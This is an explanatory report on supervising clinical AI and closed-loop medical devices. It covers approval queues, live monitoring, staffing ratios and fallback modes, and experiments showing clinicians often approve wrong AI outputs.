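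The study also provides little evidence about the patients for whom live supervision matters most. No participant needed emergency care, so AMIE's ability to recognise an emergency in a real clinic remains untested. Patients may also have been less likely to challenge AMIE, for example with claims they had found online, because they knew a physician was watching. Two further patients started a chat but left the study when it emerged that they wanted to discuss a pregnancy or a mental health problem, which their recorded complaints had not shown. Such patients would also use a service without a supervisor. Alphabet funded this study too.

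The supervision also limited who could take part. Screen sharing required a laptop or desktop computer, so patients with only a phone were ineligible. About 7% of those who enrolled could not finish because of device problems. Brodeur and colleagues call this supervision resource-intensive but think it could serve as a gold standard for overseeing what a language model tells patients.

### Automated insulin delivery

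Automated insulin systems, the best-known closed-loop devices, combine a glucose sensor, a control program and a pump. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin of their own. Too much insulin can lower their glucose until they lose consciousness, and too little can cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

Most current systems are hybrids. According to *Digital Health in Diabetes Care*, the most advanced ones adjust background insulin continually and can add correction doses when glucose spikes, but the user must still enter the carbohydrates in each meal. The user therefore makes some dosing decisions and supervises others.

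Insulet's Omnipod 5 system delivers insulin automatically within set limits. Its control program recalculates delivery every five minutes and can raise, lower or pause it, according to FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*. The user chooses the glucose target from a fixed range, originally 110 to 150 mg/dL, and can switch off the automation at any time and return to a preset insulin programme.

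FDA's original conditions for clearing the program exclude people who are pregnant, critically ill, on dialysis or taking hydroxyurea, a drug that can make the sensor read too high and so cause an insulin overdose. They also exclude people who can't see or hear well enough to recognise the alerts. The insulin might suit these people, but they could not reliably supervise the program and take over when something went wrong.

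The alerts on Omnipod 5 cover low glucose, readings out of range and insulin delivery at its maximum. *Can Glucose Alarm Fatigue Threaten the Absolute Clinical Benefit*, a review of alarms in children and adolescents, describes a wider set across devices. Some alarms sound when glucose crosses a limit, while predictive alarms sound before it does. Predictive alarms help with the timing condition because they show the first sign of trouble sooner, so the window opens earlier. Other alarms report a failing sensor or that the system has left automatic mode.

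If Omnipod 5 receives no glucose readings for 20 minutes, it enters a limited mode and gives no more than the background insulin programmed in advance. It resumes full automation once valid readings return. Engineers call this limited state a *fallback mode*, which a device enters when it detects a fault and stops operating normally. When FDA created a regulatory class for these control programs in 2019, its special requirements included evidence that treatment stays safe when the connected devices lose contact with each other (reproduced in Innolitics' *FDA 510(k) Clearance Letter*, 2025).

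*Toward a Personalized Basal Tuner for Detecting Basal Rate Inaccuracies* reports that all existing closed-loop insulin systems revert to the user's preset background rate when they fail. A badly set or outdated rate may do little harm while the automation compensates for it, but that rate takes over when the automation fails, possibly at night. A clinic that prescribes such a device therefore has to keep the manual settings up to date, even if the patient hardly ever uses them.

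In the main trial that FDA reviewed, 240 people aged 6 to 70 used the system for about three months. The share of time their glucose was between 70 and 180 mg/dL rose from 52.5% to 68.0% in children and from 64.7% to 73.9% in adolescents and adults. Three people had severe low glucose, which the reviewers did not attribute to the device. One person had ketoacidosis, possibly related to the device, after a suspected failure at the infusion site. The trial had no control group and compared results with each group's earlier treatment, so some of the improvement may have come from taking part in a study.

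The gains were largest between midnight and six in the morning, when children's time in the target range rose by almost 23 percentage points, compared with nearly 16 over the whole day. This was probably in part because nobody was eating. The system's supervisor was usually asleep during those hours, so the users' safety depended mostly on the five-minute dosing cycle, its limits and the fallback, rather than on a person watching. An alarm could wake someone if these protections were not enough.

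During the day, the patient is unusually well placed to supervise. Gaube and colleagues, who applied their framework to insulin delivery, note that users can compare the readings with how they feel, since shakiness or sweating can signal low glucose. They can check with a finger-prick test, change the target, give insulin by hand or switch the automation off. For a young child, a parent or school nurse may have to supervise without being able to feel the symptoms.

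Pausing the pump is not always enough, because insulin already under the skin keeps working for hours. Someone whose glucose is falling fast needs sugar. Control programs therefore have to count insulin that has been delivered but has not yet taken effect, and FDA suggests including it in the limit on the total dose.

Device makers can also change how much they leave to the supervisor. The documents that Innolitics reproduces describe an Omnipod 5 update, cleared in December 2025, that lets users remain in automated mode after acknowledging one type of alert. That may spare them an interruption, but it also makes it more important that they investigate the cause before acknowledging the alert.

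### Closed-loop anaesthesia

During an operation, an anaesthetist adjusts the drugs to keep the patient unconscious without depressing the circulation too much. A closed-loop system can do part of this task. Sensors on the forehead record the brain's electrical activity, and a monitor converts it to a number called the bispectral index, which falls as anaesthesia deepens. The control program compares the index with a target and adjusts the flow of the anaesthetic propofol accordingly. An anaesthetist supervises and can take over.

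The device keeps patients near the target for longer than people do by hand. *Summary of "Closed-loop systems for automated hypnotic drug delivery during general anaesthesia"* (Eichhorn, 2026) describes a meta-analysis by Felippe and colleagues of 17 trials with 1,898 patients. The automated systems increased the time within ten points of the target by 17.6% compared with manual adjustment. Patients spent less time in overly deep anaesthesia and no more time in light anaesthesia, and they came off the breathing tube sooner. Propofol consumption did not differ.

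Felippe and colleagues conclude that the automated systems have a superior safety profile in controlling depth of anaesthesia. This doesn't show that patients come to less harm, since the main outcome was a number on a monitor. The trials also compared a supervised device with an anaesthetist working by hand, so they can't show how much of the result depended on the supervision. An older review, *Performance of closed-loop systems for intravenous drug administration* by Spataru, Eiben and Pluddemann, searched the literature up to November 2022 and described the technology as a research tool with an uncertain balance of risk and benefit. The newer trials strengthen the case for the control programs but don't show what happens in rare failures.

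A safe fallback is harder to find in automated anaesthesia than in a chat. *Clinical evaluation of bispectral index‐guided closed‐loop infusion of propofol for preschool children* notes that overly deep anaesthesia can depress the circulation, while anaesthesia that is too light can leave the patient aware during surgery. If the sensor comes loose, neither stopping the drug nor raising the dose is safe. The FDA gives the example of a device that keeps delivering the drug at a preset rate while it notifies the user. This gives the user time to respond, but only a limited amount, because the patient's needs change during surgery.

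The anaesthetist who takes over needs to know what has happened so far. FDA recommends that the device show how much drug it has given, the recent history of the patient's vital signs, why the mode changed and how to fix the problem. If the anaesthetist later switches the automation back on, the device should prompt them to enter any drugs they gave in the meantime. Otherwise it might count only its own doses and exceed the safe total dose.

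FDA also warns that a closed-loop device can hide the signs a supervisor relies on. Suppose a patient is bleeding slowly during surgery, and an automated pump keeps their blood pressure normal by giving more and more of a drug that raises it. The pressure alarm never sounds, but an anaesthetist adjusting the drug by hand would have noticed the need for repeated increases. The display therefore has to show the rising dose as prominently as the steady pressure, and the device should raise an alert when it approaches its limits.

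### When a stop button is not enough

Oversight can fail even when a person is watching and has a button to press. Suppose an insulin pump has a stop button but no fallback programme. Pressing the button would end an overdose, but a patient with type 1 diabetes can't go without insulin for long. *Automated insulin delivery in older adults with type 1 diabetes* lists ketoacidosis among the risks when a pump malfunctions or the infusion is interrupted. *Challenges in and opportunities for individualising diabetes technology*, a position statement by the European and American diabetes associations, also links pump failure to ketoacidosis and says that training and follow-up are needed. The patient needs a way to get insulin without the pump and has to know how to use it.

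The same problem can arise in a clinic that has handed all its prescription renewals to an AI system and moved the staff who did them to other work. Switching the system off on a Friday afternoon would leave hundreds of patients waiting for tablets. AMIE was easier to stop because a physician was already on the call and the patient had an appointment within days.

If an irreversible action does all its harm as soon as the system acts, the intervention window is zero and no supervisor can meet the timing condition. A message that wrongly tells someone they have cancer is close to this. A correction an hour later is worth sending, but it can't undo the distress the person has already felt. The clinic can require approval for such an action, or hold the message for a fixed period in which a supervisor can cancel it. The delay creates an intervention window, but it relies on somebody checking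 the message before the period ends.

Closed-loop devices limit the harm from irreversible actions by making each one small. Insulin can't be removed once a pump has delivered it, but Omnipod 5 gives tiny doses and recalculates every five minutes, so one wrong dose does little damage and later doses can compensate. This works only if the errors aren't all in the same direction. A sensor that reads too high for three hours would produce dozens of small overdoses that together could be as dangerous as a single large one.

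Some devices act too fast for anyone to supervise each step. *Principles of Physiological Closed-Loop Controllers in Neuromodulation* (2025) describes the RNS System, a brain implant that detects abnormal activity and immediately delivers stimulation. The paper places humans "on the loop", but they are researchers who study recorded data and update the control program over hours, days or months, which this report calls later review. The patient is closer to a live supervisor, since they can suspend treatment by holding a magnet within an inch of the implant, unless someone has disabled the feature. But the patient can only pause the whole therapy, and each pulse is over before anyone could stop it. The device's limits and automatic fallback modes therefore have to protect against a bad pulse.

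A supervisor may also see all of the system's output without seeing the patient. For example, suppose a nurse remotely monitors insulin pumps for people at home, and one patient takes paracetamol, which can make some glucose sensors read too high. The nurse sees high glucose and a rising insulin dose that looks right for the reading. The numbers agree because they all come from the same faulty measurement, but the patient is starting to shake from low blood sugar.

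More time at the screen would not help this nurse, who needs information that does not pass through the system, such as a finger-prick result or a phone call to the patient. In the Boston study, one of the three remarks served that purpose. The supervisor had read the whole chat but still needed to ask the patient directly about symptoms before ruling out an emergency.

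## Staffing and delay under each mode

Approval before action takes a few minutes of a reviewer's time for every proposal, so a busy day requires more reviewers or leads to longer waits. Live monitoring takes a supervisor's time for every hour the system runs, however often it acts.

### The approval queue

Suppose three doctors share the job of approving prescription renewals for a group of clinics, and a review takes three minutes on average. Together they can clear 60 renewals an hour. If only 40 arrive, the doctors have a third of their time to spare, but some renewals may still have to wait because they arrive unevenly and some take longer to review. Four may come in within a minute, and one of them may need ten minutes of reading.

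Queueing theory, which engineers first developed for telephone exchanges, gives the average wait. If proposals arrive at random and review times also vary at random (strictly, if they follow an exponential distribution), then:

*mean wait in hours = chance that every reviewer is busy ÷ (cases the reviewers can clear per hour − cases arriving per hour)*

At 40 renewals an hour, the chance that all three doctors are busy is 44%. The mean wait is this chance divided by the spare capacity of 20 cases an hour, or about 1.3 minutes. At 55 renewals an hour, the chance rises to 85% and the spare capacity falls to 5 cases an hour, so the mean wait is about 10 minutes.

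| Renewals per hour | Share of reviewers' time in use | Mean wait | Cases that wait over 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 67% | 1.3 min | almost none |
| 50 | 83% | 4.2 min | 0.5% |
| 55 | 92% | 10 min | 7% |
| 58 | 97% | 28 min | 34% |

From the first row to the third, the workload grows by 38% and the wait becomes nearly eight times as long. At 60 or more renewals an hour, the queue keeps growing until fewer come in. The waits in the table are long-run averages, so a ten-minute burst adds less delay than the table suggests, but a backlog that builds up in the morning can last well into the afternoon.

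The doctors' spare time therefore keeps the wait short. A manager who sees three reviewers idle for a third of the day might move one to other work. The remaining two could clear 40 renewals an hour, the same number that arrive, and the backlog would have no upper limit.

The wait also depends on whether the doctors share one queue. A clinic might prefer to send each renewal to the patient's own doctor, who may spot something another doctor would miss. That splits one queue into three, so a renewal can wait for one doctor while another has nothing to do. With the same doctors and the same total number of renewals, the mean wait becomes 6 minutes at 40 renewals an hour and 33 minutes at 55.

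These delays are usually acceptable for a lisinopril renewal but may not be for an urgent order in the same queue. The clinic can let urgent cases go first, but the others then wait longer. The hours reviewers work can affect delays even more than the number of reviewers. If the reviewers leave at 6 p.m. and return at 8 a.m., a proposal that arrives just after 6 p.m. waits almost 14 hours.

### Shortening each review

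A manager faced with a ten-minute wait at 55 renewals an hour can hire a fourth reviewer, which would cut the mean wait to about one minute. Telling the three existing reviewers to spend two minutes on each case instead of three would cut it to about 40 seconds, at no cost and on the same day.

Shortening each review by a minute removes 55 minutes of checking from every hour, almost exactly what a fourth reviewer would have supplied. In that minute, the doctor might have opened the record and noticed that the potassium result was a year old. A clinic that tracks only waiting times and the number of cases cleared would see an improvement. To detect the loss, it would also have to count the errors its reviewers catch.

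Reviewers may also speed up without being told to when they see a long queue. Their checks would then be shortest when the clinic is busiest, and the monthly average review time would not show this.

The clinic has better ways to shorten a queue. It can put the evidence on the approval screen, so that the same check takes less time. It can add reviewers at the hours when most proposals arrive. It can also decide openly that some low-risk renewals no longer need approval and move them to live monitoring or later review.

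Another option is to limit what the system proposes. Software can produce proposals very easily, but each one takes up a person's time. Hospitals that introduced AI-drafted messages have already had this problem.

### Measured review times for messages

Patients now send their doctors many messages through online portals. In many hospitals, an AI system drafts the reply, and a clinician has to check it before it goes out. This is approval before action, and record systems log how long the check takes.

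Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, followed 100 physicians at a Dutch academic hospital for 16 weeks in 2024. Each physician saw the patient's message and a draft by GPT-4, then chose to start from either the draft or a blank reply. They started from the draft for 58% of 919 messages, but discarded nearly all of the draft in more than half of those cases.

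| Median time | Blank reply | Draft mostly discarded | Draft at least partly kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| From last viewing the message to starting the reply | 34 s | 54 s | 53 s |
| Writing or editing | 88 s | 100 s | 74 s |
| Total | 157 s | 171 s | 153 s |

Physicians who kept some of the draft spent 14 fewer seconds writing but 19 more seconds before they began. The difference in total time, 153 seconds against 157, could easily be due to chance. The physicians chose when to use the draft, so the three columns may contain different kinds of messages. The draft was also on screen when they chose a blank reply, so the study doesn't measure how long they would have taken without the system.

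*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the logs of 75 staff at a New York health system between October 2023 and August 2024. They used AI-drafted replies to patient messages 19.4% of the time. The median response time was 24 seconds shorter with a draft (331 seconds, compared with 355 without one), according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*.

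But the system drafted a reply to every message, and staff never answered 80% of them. Suppose that out of 100 messages, staff used the draft for all 20 that they answered and saved 24 seconds each time, or eight minutes in total. Spending six seconds glancing at each of the other 80 drafts would cancel that saving. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* quotes the researchers' estimate that reading a draft adds about 135% to the time needed to read the patient's message alone. The researchers recommend drafting replies only to messages for which staff are likely to use one.

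Other studies also found little or no time saved. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, describe a primary care trial in which physicians with access to drafts spent longer reading, took as long as before to reply and sent longer messages. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, found inconsistent time savings across 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, although many clinicians felt their burden was lighter. They may be right even if they saved no time, since correcting a text can be less tiring than starting one.

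The strongest negative claim, that physicians may spend longer editing an AI draft than they would have spent writing the reply, has weaker support. It appears in Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), which is based on the paper *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026). The paper started from 146,000 real conversations, but used 144,000 of them to train models and drew its test messages from the rest. The researchers estimated how much editing the AI drafts would need by comparing them with clinicians' replies. They did not time anyone, and Patient Care Online (2026) notes that they left actual editing time to future work.

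Most of the measured times come from drafts that GPT-4 wrote in 2023 and 2024, and newer or better-adapted systems need less correction. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), clinicians rated replies to 51 messages and thought that drafts from two models run by their own institution would need less editing than the standard drafts from Epic, a widely used record system. But less editing may not make the review much shorter. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians changed only about 8% of the AI's text across 24 cases, yet reported no significant time saving, because they were responsible for the whole report and had to check all of it. Three physicians are too few to settle the matter, but the finding is consistent with the Dutch times, where reading the drafts took up the time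 saved on writing. As drafts improve, reading will make up more of the review, and reviewers can shorten the reading only by checking less.

### Measured review times for clinical notes

AI scribes have saved more time than AI-drafted messages. A scribe is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, which the clinician then edits and signs. *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, April 2026) covered 8,581 clinicians at five US academic institutions, 1,809 of whom had received a scribe. For every eight hours of scheduled patient care, having a scribe was associated with 16 fewer minutes of documentation, about 10% less, and 13.4 fewer minutes in the record system overall. Work outside scheduled hours did not change significantly. Clinicians with a scribe saw about one extra patient every two weeks.

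Most of these clinicians had volunteered for the scribe, and volunteers may differ from their colleagues. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) avoided that problem by randomly assigning 238 physicians to one of two scribes or to a control group. Rotenstein and colleagues report that one product reduced documentation time by 9.5% and the other made no clear difference.

Comparison groups matter because documentation can get faster for reasons other than the scribe. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes* reports that time per note fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes among 3,442 physicians after they began using a scribe, and from 5.0 to 4.7 minutes among non-users in the same setting. Subtracting the non-users' improvement reduces the users' half-minute saving to about 12 seconds.

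Clinicians' own estimates can also overstate the time saved. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, most physicians said that the scribe saved them hours each week, but the logs of frequent users showed an average saving of 13.6 minutes a day. A manager who plans staffing from a survey may therefore overestimate how much time clinicians will have. Simulations can overstate savings too. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, scribes cut documentation time by 69.1% in simulated consultations, about seven times the reduction that Rotenstein and colleagues found in real clinics. The 40% saving in physician time in the guardrailed AMIE study also came from simulated cases.

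The time needed to check a note varies widely. *Eliminating Nonvalue-Added Tasks in Health Care* reports that physicians in an orthopaedic office took 55 seconds to edit an AI-written note, against 81 seconds to write one. In a simulation included in the review *For the record* (O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), clinicians needed an average of four and a half minutes. Three reviewers could clear 196 notes an hour at the first speed and 40 at the second. A clinic therefore has to time its own reviewers on its own cases to calculate staffing, rather than rely on a published review time.

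It also has to find out what the reviewers achieve in that time. O'Kane and colleagues cite a study of notes produced by speech recognition, in which human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Where drafts are that poor, review is well worth the time, and shortening it is likely to let errors through.

### Paying for hours watched

The staff time needed for live monitoring depends on how long someone has to watch. If a system renews five prescriptions an hour, a reviewer who takes three minutes to approve each one spends 15 minutes on approvals and can see patients for the other 45. A supervisor monitoring the same system live has to be there for the full hour.

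At 20 renewals an hour, each mode needs one person. Above that, live monitoring needs fewer staff. For example, 60 renewals an hour would fully occupy three reviewers, while one supervisor can monitor them all but has one minute for each renewal instead of three. Most of the saving comes from checking less closely, which is reasonable only if a mistake does little harm or can still be corrected after a later check.

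Live monitoring is harder to combine with other work than prior approval is. A doctor on call can approve an occasional order between other tasks, because the order waits. If a supervisor leaves a live system to do something else, it keeps acting with no one watching to override it.

Live monitoring therefore suits systems that act often. Where problems are rare, a hospital pays for many uneventful hours. *Indication‐specific event rates among hospitalized patients undergoing continuous cardiac monitoring* analysed 72,199 orders for heart monitoring at the Cleveland Clinic, each covering up to 72 hours. Only 3.7% led to an emergency team call. Each call therefore took up to about 1,900 hours of patient monitoring, or nearly 50 hours of a technician's time if each technician watches 40 patients.

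### One supervisor, ten sessions

In the AMIE clinic study, each physician watched one conversation at a time, so supervision took at least as long as the conversations. Having each supervisor watch several sessions at once would reduce the staff time needed, and a service with thousands of conversations a day would want one person to watch ten.

If each session needs two minutes of the supervisor's attention an hour, ten sessions need 20 minutes, which leaves the supervisor free two-thirds of the time. But the supervisor may still be busy with one session when another needs attention.

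When a problem starts in one session, each of the other nine has a 1 in 30 chance of needing attention at that moment. If the sessions are independent, the chance that at least one of them does is:

*1 − (29/30)⁹ ≈ 0.26*

Roughly a quarter of new problems arise while the supervisor is dealing with another. That share is about 13% with five sessions and 47% with twenty.

How much a delay matters depends on the intervention window. If each problem takes two minutes to handle, a second problem that arises meanwhile waits about one minute on average for the supervisor. That wait will not harm a patient reading slightly wrong advice in a chat, but it may harm one who has stopped breathing after a wrong bolus.

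Two supervisors cover twenty sessions better by sharing them than by watching ten each. When they share, both are busy only about 13% of the time when a new problem starts, compared with 26% for one person watching ten sessions alone. But each must then keep track of all twenty sessions, and they need a clear rule about who takes which problem, or each may assume that the other has it.

The calculation also assumes that problems arise independently. A faulty software update or a failed network connection could affect all ten sessions at once, and then nine of the ten patients would have to wait. A hospital that plans to have one supervisor for every ten sessions needs a way to stop or slow all of them together, and enough people nearby to take over care.

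### Cover by day and night

A system that runs day and night needs supervision throughout. Covering one post for all 168 hours of the week takes 168 ÷ 40 = 4.2 full-time staff who each work 40 hours. If each person is away for six weeks a year on holiday, sick leave and training, the post needs almost 4.8 full-time staff. Spread over ten sessions, that is nearly half a full-time job per session.

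Approval needs the same round-the-clock cover if any proposals are urgent. For prescription renewals, the clinic can let the queue build up overnight and staff the post only in the daytime, which takes about one person instead of nearly five. It could also limit live monitoring to the daytime by switching the system off at night, provided patients can manage without it until morning.

Bedside staff can also call a remote specialist when they need one. *The Case for Telemedicine-Enhanced Nighttime Staffing in a Neuro-ICU* describes an intensive care unit for brain and nerve conditions that replaced its on-site night specialists with a remote service. The unit employed four fewer physicians and two more nurse practitioners, and staff activated the remote link about 10 times a month. With so few calls, a specialist can cover other units as well. However, the specialist sees only what bedside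 staff call about, so this is escalation rather than live monitoring.

### Ratios in remote intensive care

Hospitals have monitored patients remotely for decades, and their staffing ratios are the closest guide to how many AI systems one person could supervise. The comparison is imperfect because remote monitoring staff watch patients whom other people are treating, while a person supervising an AI system watches software that is giving the treatment.

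*Effectiveness and Cost Analysis of Implementation of Tele-ICU* (Kikuyama, Ohbe and colleagues, 2026) examines a remote centre in Tokyo that supports 60 beds in two hospitals. A nurse is on duty at all hours and is responsible for up to 50 patients. The team also includes a specialist doctor and a clerical assistant. The remote doctors advise but don't issue orders.

The ratio of one remote nurse to 50 patients does not include the staff in the units. Most of these beds have at least one nurse for every two patients, so 50 patients would have about 25 nurses within reach. These bedside nurses may catch what the remote nurse misses, and they can act on what the remote nurse spots. A hospital that copied the ratio but removed bedside nurses would lose both protections.

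The researchers compared 26,684 admissions from the four years before the service began and the four years after. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, in-hospital mortality fell by 2.6 percentage points when the service started. It then rose by 0.67 points a year relative to the earlier trend, which would cancel the initial fall by about the end of the four-year follow-up. Costs fell by 221,000 yen (about $1,480) per patient, but the fall was not statistically significant when the researchers excluded the pandemic period. The study had no comparison hospitals, so other changes at the time could explain part of the fall in mortality.

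Even for doctors at the bedside, the number of patients each doctor is assigned is rarely based on evidence about what is safe. Thomasian, Gershengorn and Wunsch (2026) say in *The intensive care unit balancing act* that it depends mainly on how many beds the unit has, and that demand and severity of illness can vary widely from day to day. A ratio that works on an average day may fail when several patients deteriorate at once.

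### Ratios and response times in heart monitoring

Central heart monitoring is closer to supervising many automated sessions. Technicians in a separate room watch the heart rhythms of patients on ordinary wards and phone a nurse when something looks wrong. *Patient load effects on response time to critical arrhythmias in cardiac telemetry* (2015) is still the best experiment on how many patients one person can watch. The researchers randomly assigned 42 technicians and nurses to watch 16, 24, 32, 40 or 48 patients for four hours in a laboratory. During the session, one simulated patient went into ventricular fibrillation, a rhythm in which the heart stops pumping blood.

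Response times rose with the number of patients. Participants watching 48 patients failed to report the emergency within 20 seconds significantly more often than any other group. The experiment doesn't prove that watching 40 patients is safe, since performance was already declining at lower numbers and the experiment lasted four hours, much less than a normal shift.

The technician then has to reach someone who can treat the patient. Segall, Joines and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Remote Cardiac Monitoring System Design on Response Time*, staged emergencies in six working units at three hospitals. Units with the monitoring station on the ward responded faster than those with a remote one, and nurses with a heavier workload responded more slowly. Calls that went through an intermediary arrived sooner than calls made directly to the nurse, perhaps because a nurse busy with a patient can't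 answer the phone. Staff experience made no difference. These results suggest that a hospital planning to supervise AI from a control room should count ward staff as part of the supervision.

Some hospitals assign far more than 48 patients to each person. In Cleveland Clinic's *Advanced Technology and Innovative Staffing Push the Envelope in Cardiac Monitoring*, a cardiologist says about a dozen people monitor more than a thousand patients. An algorithm picks out the few who may need attention, and a technician checks their heart rhythm, vital signs and chart before phoning the ward. Each technician is responsible for more than 80 patients but reviews only a handful at a time.

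This ratio is only as safe as the algorithm, because the technicians are unlikely to look at a patient it has passed over. The monitoring also creates work for nurses, and the technicians' staffing ratio does not include that time. Cleveland Clinic's *Centralized Cardiac Telemetry Monitoring Slashes Alarm Fatigue Saves Lives* reports 410,534 notifications to 61 nursing units in the first 13 months, or about 43 an hour. Around 42% of them concerned loose leads and other interruptions to the monitoring, according to *Feasibility and Usability of Patch-based Continuous Cardiac Rhythm Monitoring*, and a nurse had to deal with each of these.

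### Which mode is feasible for six common actions

Whether a hospital can use a given mode for an action depends mostly on how much harm a delay would do, whether staff can reverse the action, and how often it occurs. For example, an insulin pump that recalculates the dose every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day. If each approval took three minutes, approving them all would take more than 14 hours a day for a single patient, and most approvals would come too late to be useful. A clinician can still approve the limits and background rate the pump works from. Anaesthetic dosing also changes too fast for approval, and the supervisor has to be in the room because there is so little time to override a dose.

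Scan triage software moves scans that may show an emergency, such as bleeding in the brain, to the top of the radiologist's list. Requiring approval for each move makes little sense, since a radiologist who opens the scan to approve the move might as well read it. The radiologist can monitor the list and reorder it, but won't easily notice an urgent scan that the software has left near the bottom. A fixed limit on how long any scan may wait would reduce the risk of a long delay.

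Messages and discharge orders both allow time for approval. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues cite figures of up to 20 messages and 50 minutes in the inbox per clinician per day, a heavy but manageable load. Discharge orders are less frequent and harder to reverse, because a patient who deteriorates at home may be far from help. Delaying a discharge by a few hours mainly keeps a bed occupied, although another patient may be waiting for it in the emergency department.

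The entries below are judgments for typical cases, and an unusual patient can change any of them.

| Action | Cost of waiting | Reversibility | Volume | Feasible mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescription renewal | Low while the patient has tablets, then rising | Good until the patient collects the tablets, partial afterwards | High, mostly routine | Approval; live monitoring for stable patients if staff can cancel in time |
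| Reply to a patient message | Usually low, high if the message describes an emergency | A correction helps if the patient has not yet acted | Up to about 20 a day per clinician | Approval, with urgent messages sent straight to a person |
| Insulin adjustment | High within minutes to hours | None for a delivered dose, though sugar or later doses can compensate | Up to 288 a day per patient | Live monitoring by the patient or a carer; approval for changes to the settings |
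| Anaesthetic dosing | High within seconds to minutes | Poor, since the drug has to wear off | Near-continuous during surgery | Live monitoring by an anaesthetist in the room |
| Urgent scan triage | High within minutes for a stroke or bleeding | Easy to reorder the list, but lost time is gone | High in a large hospital | Live monitoring by the radiologist, with a maximum wait for every scan |
| Discharge order | Moderate, mainly an occupied bed | Poor once the patient is at home | Low for each doctor | Approval |

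## Automation bias: how often clinicians approve wrong outputs

A clinician who reviews 20 prescription renewals an hour makes care safer only by stopping the wrong ones. Experiments can measure how many wrong outputs clinicians stop, because the researchers know which outputs are wrong. In several experiments, clinicians approved more than half of the wrong outputs.

### Wrong advice to AI-trained physicians

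Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who were better prepared than most. All had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. The trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran from June to August 2025 and later appeared in *NEJM AI*.

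Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o and ordinary reference sources, but they didn't have to. Half the physicians got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three doctors who didn't know which group a physician was in scored each answer's list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

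The physicians who received flawed recommendations scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those who received error-free ones. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians who received flawed recommendations ranked the correct diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group.

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the first group's cases came with good advice. If those physicians did as well as the control group on those three cases, they scored about 28 points lower than the control group on the other three. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who read a wrong recommendation was probably larger still.

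The 44 physicians in the trial were still susceptible to automation bias after 20 hours of AI literacy training. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) reports that the training made no difference to this bias, but the trial can't show whether it helped because all the physicians had taken the course, leaving no untrained group for comparison.

No group worked without AI, either. The 14 points are the difference between the groups given good and bad advice, and part of that may come from good advice improving the control group's performance. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, classes findings from trials without the necessary comparison group as a "signal", meaning a reason for further research rather than a demonstrated effect.

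### Wrong drafts in a simulated inbox

The physicians in Qazi's study wrote their own answers and used the AI as an adviser, whereas a reviewer under approval before action starts from a finished text. Biro and colleagues (2025) tested the latter situation in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*. They gave 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore-Washington area a simulated inbox of 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply to edit and send.

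Four of the drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists:

- a misspelt drug name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a reply that overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis as a stomach bug

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 physicians missed an average of 66.6% of the four errors in AI-generated drafts. At least 13 physicians missed each error, and only one caught all four. Between 35% and 45% sent each wrong draft without edits.

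These figures show that editing a draft is poor evidence of checking it. For each wrong draft, at most nine physicians made no edits before sending it, but at least 13 left the error in, so at least four edited the text and still missed the error. A clinic that took editing as proof of proper review would have counted those physicians' drafts as properly reviewed.

Physicians could not spot the two clinical errors from the drafts alone. A reply about stomach viruses can be sensible and well written, and wrong only because of what the parent described. To catch the error, the physician had to read the parent's message and think about the child before judging the reply, which five of the 20 did.

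Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use. But all of them worked with drafts, so the study can't show how many would have missed the blood clot if they had written the reply themselves.

### How much experience helps

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether experienced reviewers are harder to mislead. Each of 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each one a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images that helps decide what happens next. The screen showed a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

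| Radiologists | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was right, readers at all three experience levels performed almost equally well. A hospital that tested its reviewers only on cases the system got right could therefore conclude that junior radiologists check its output as well as senior ones. When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced readers were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still chose the wrong category more than half the time.

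The most experienced group had only five radiologists, and choosing a neighbouring category doesn't always change a patient's care. According to Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers also did not compare these results with results from reading without AI. As in Qazi's trial, some of the gap may be because correct suggestions helped the radiologists.

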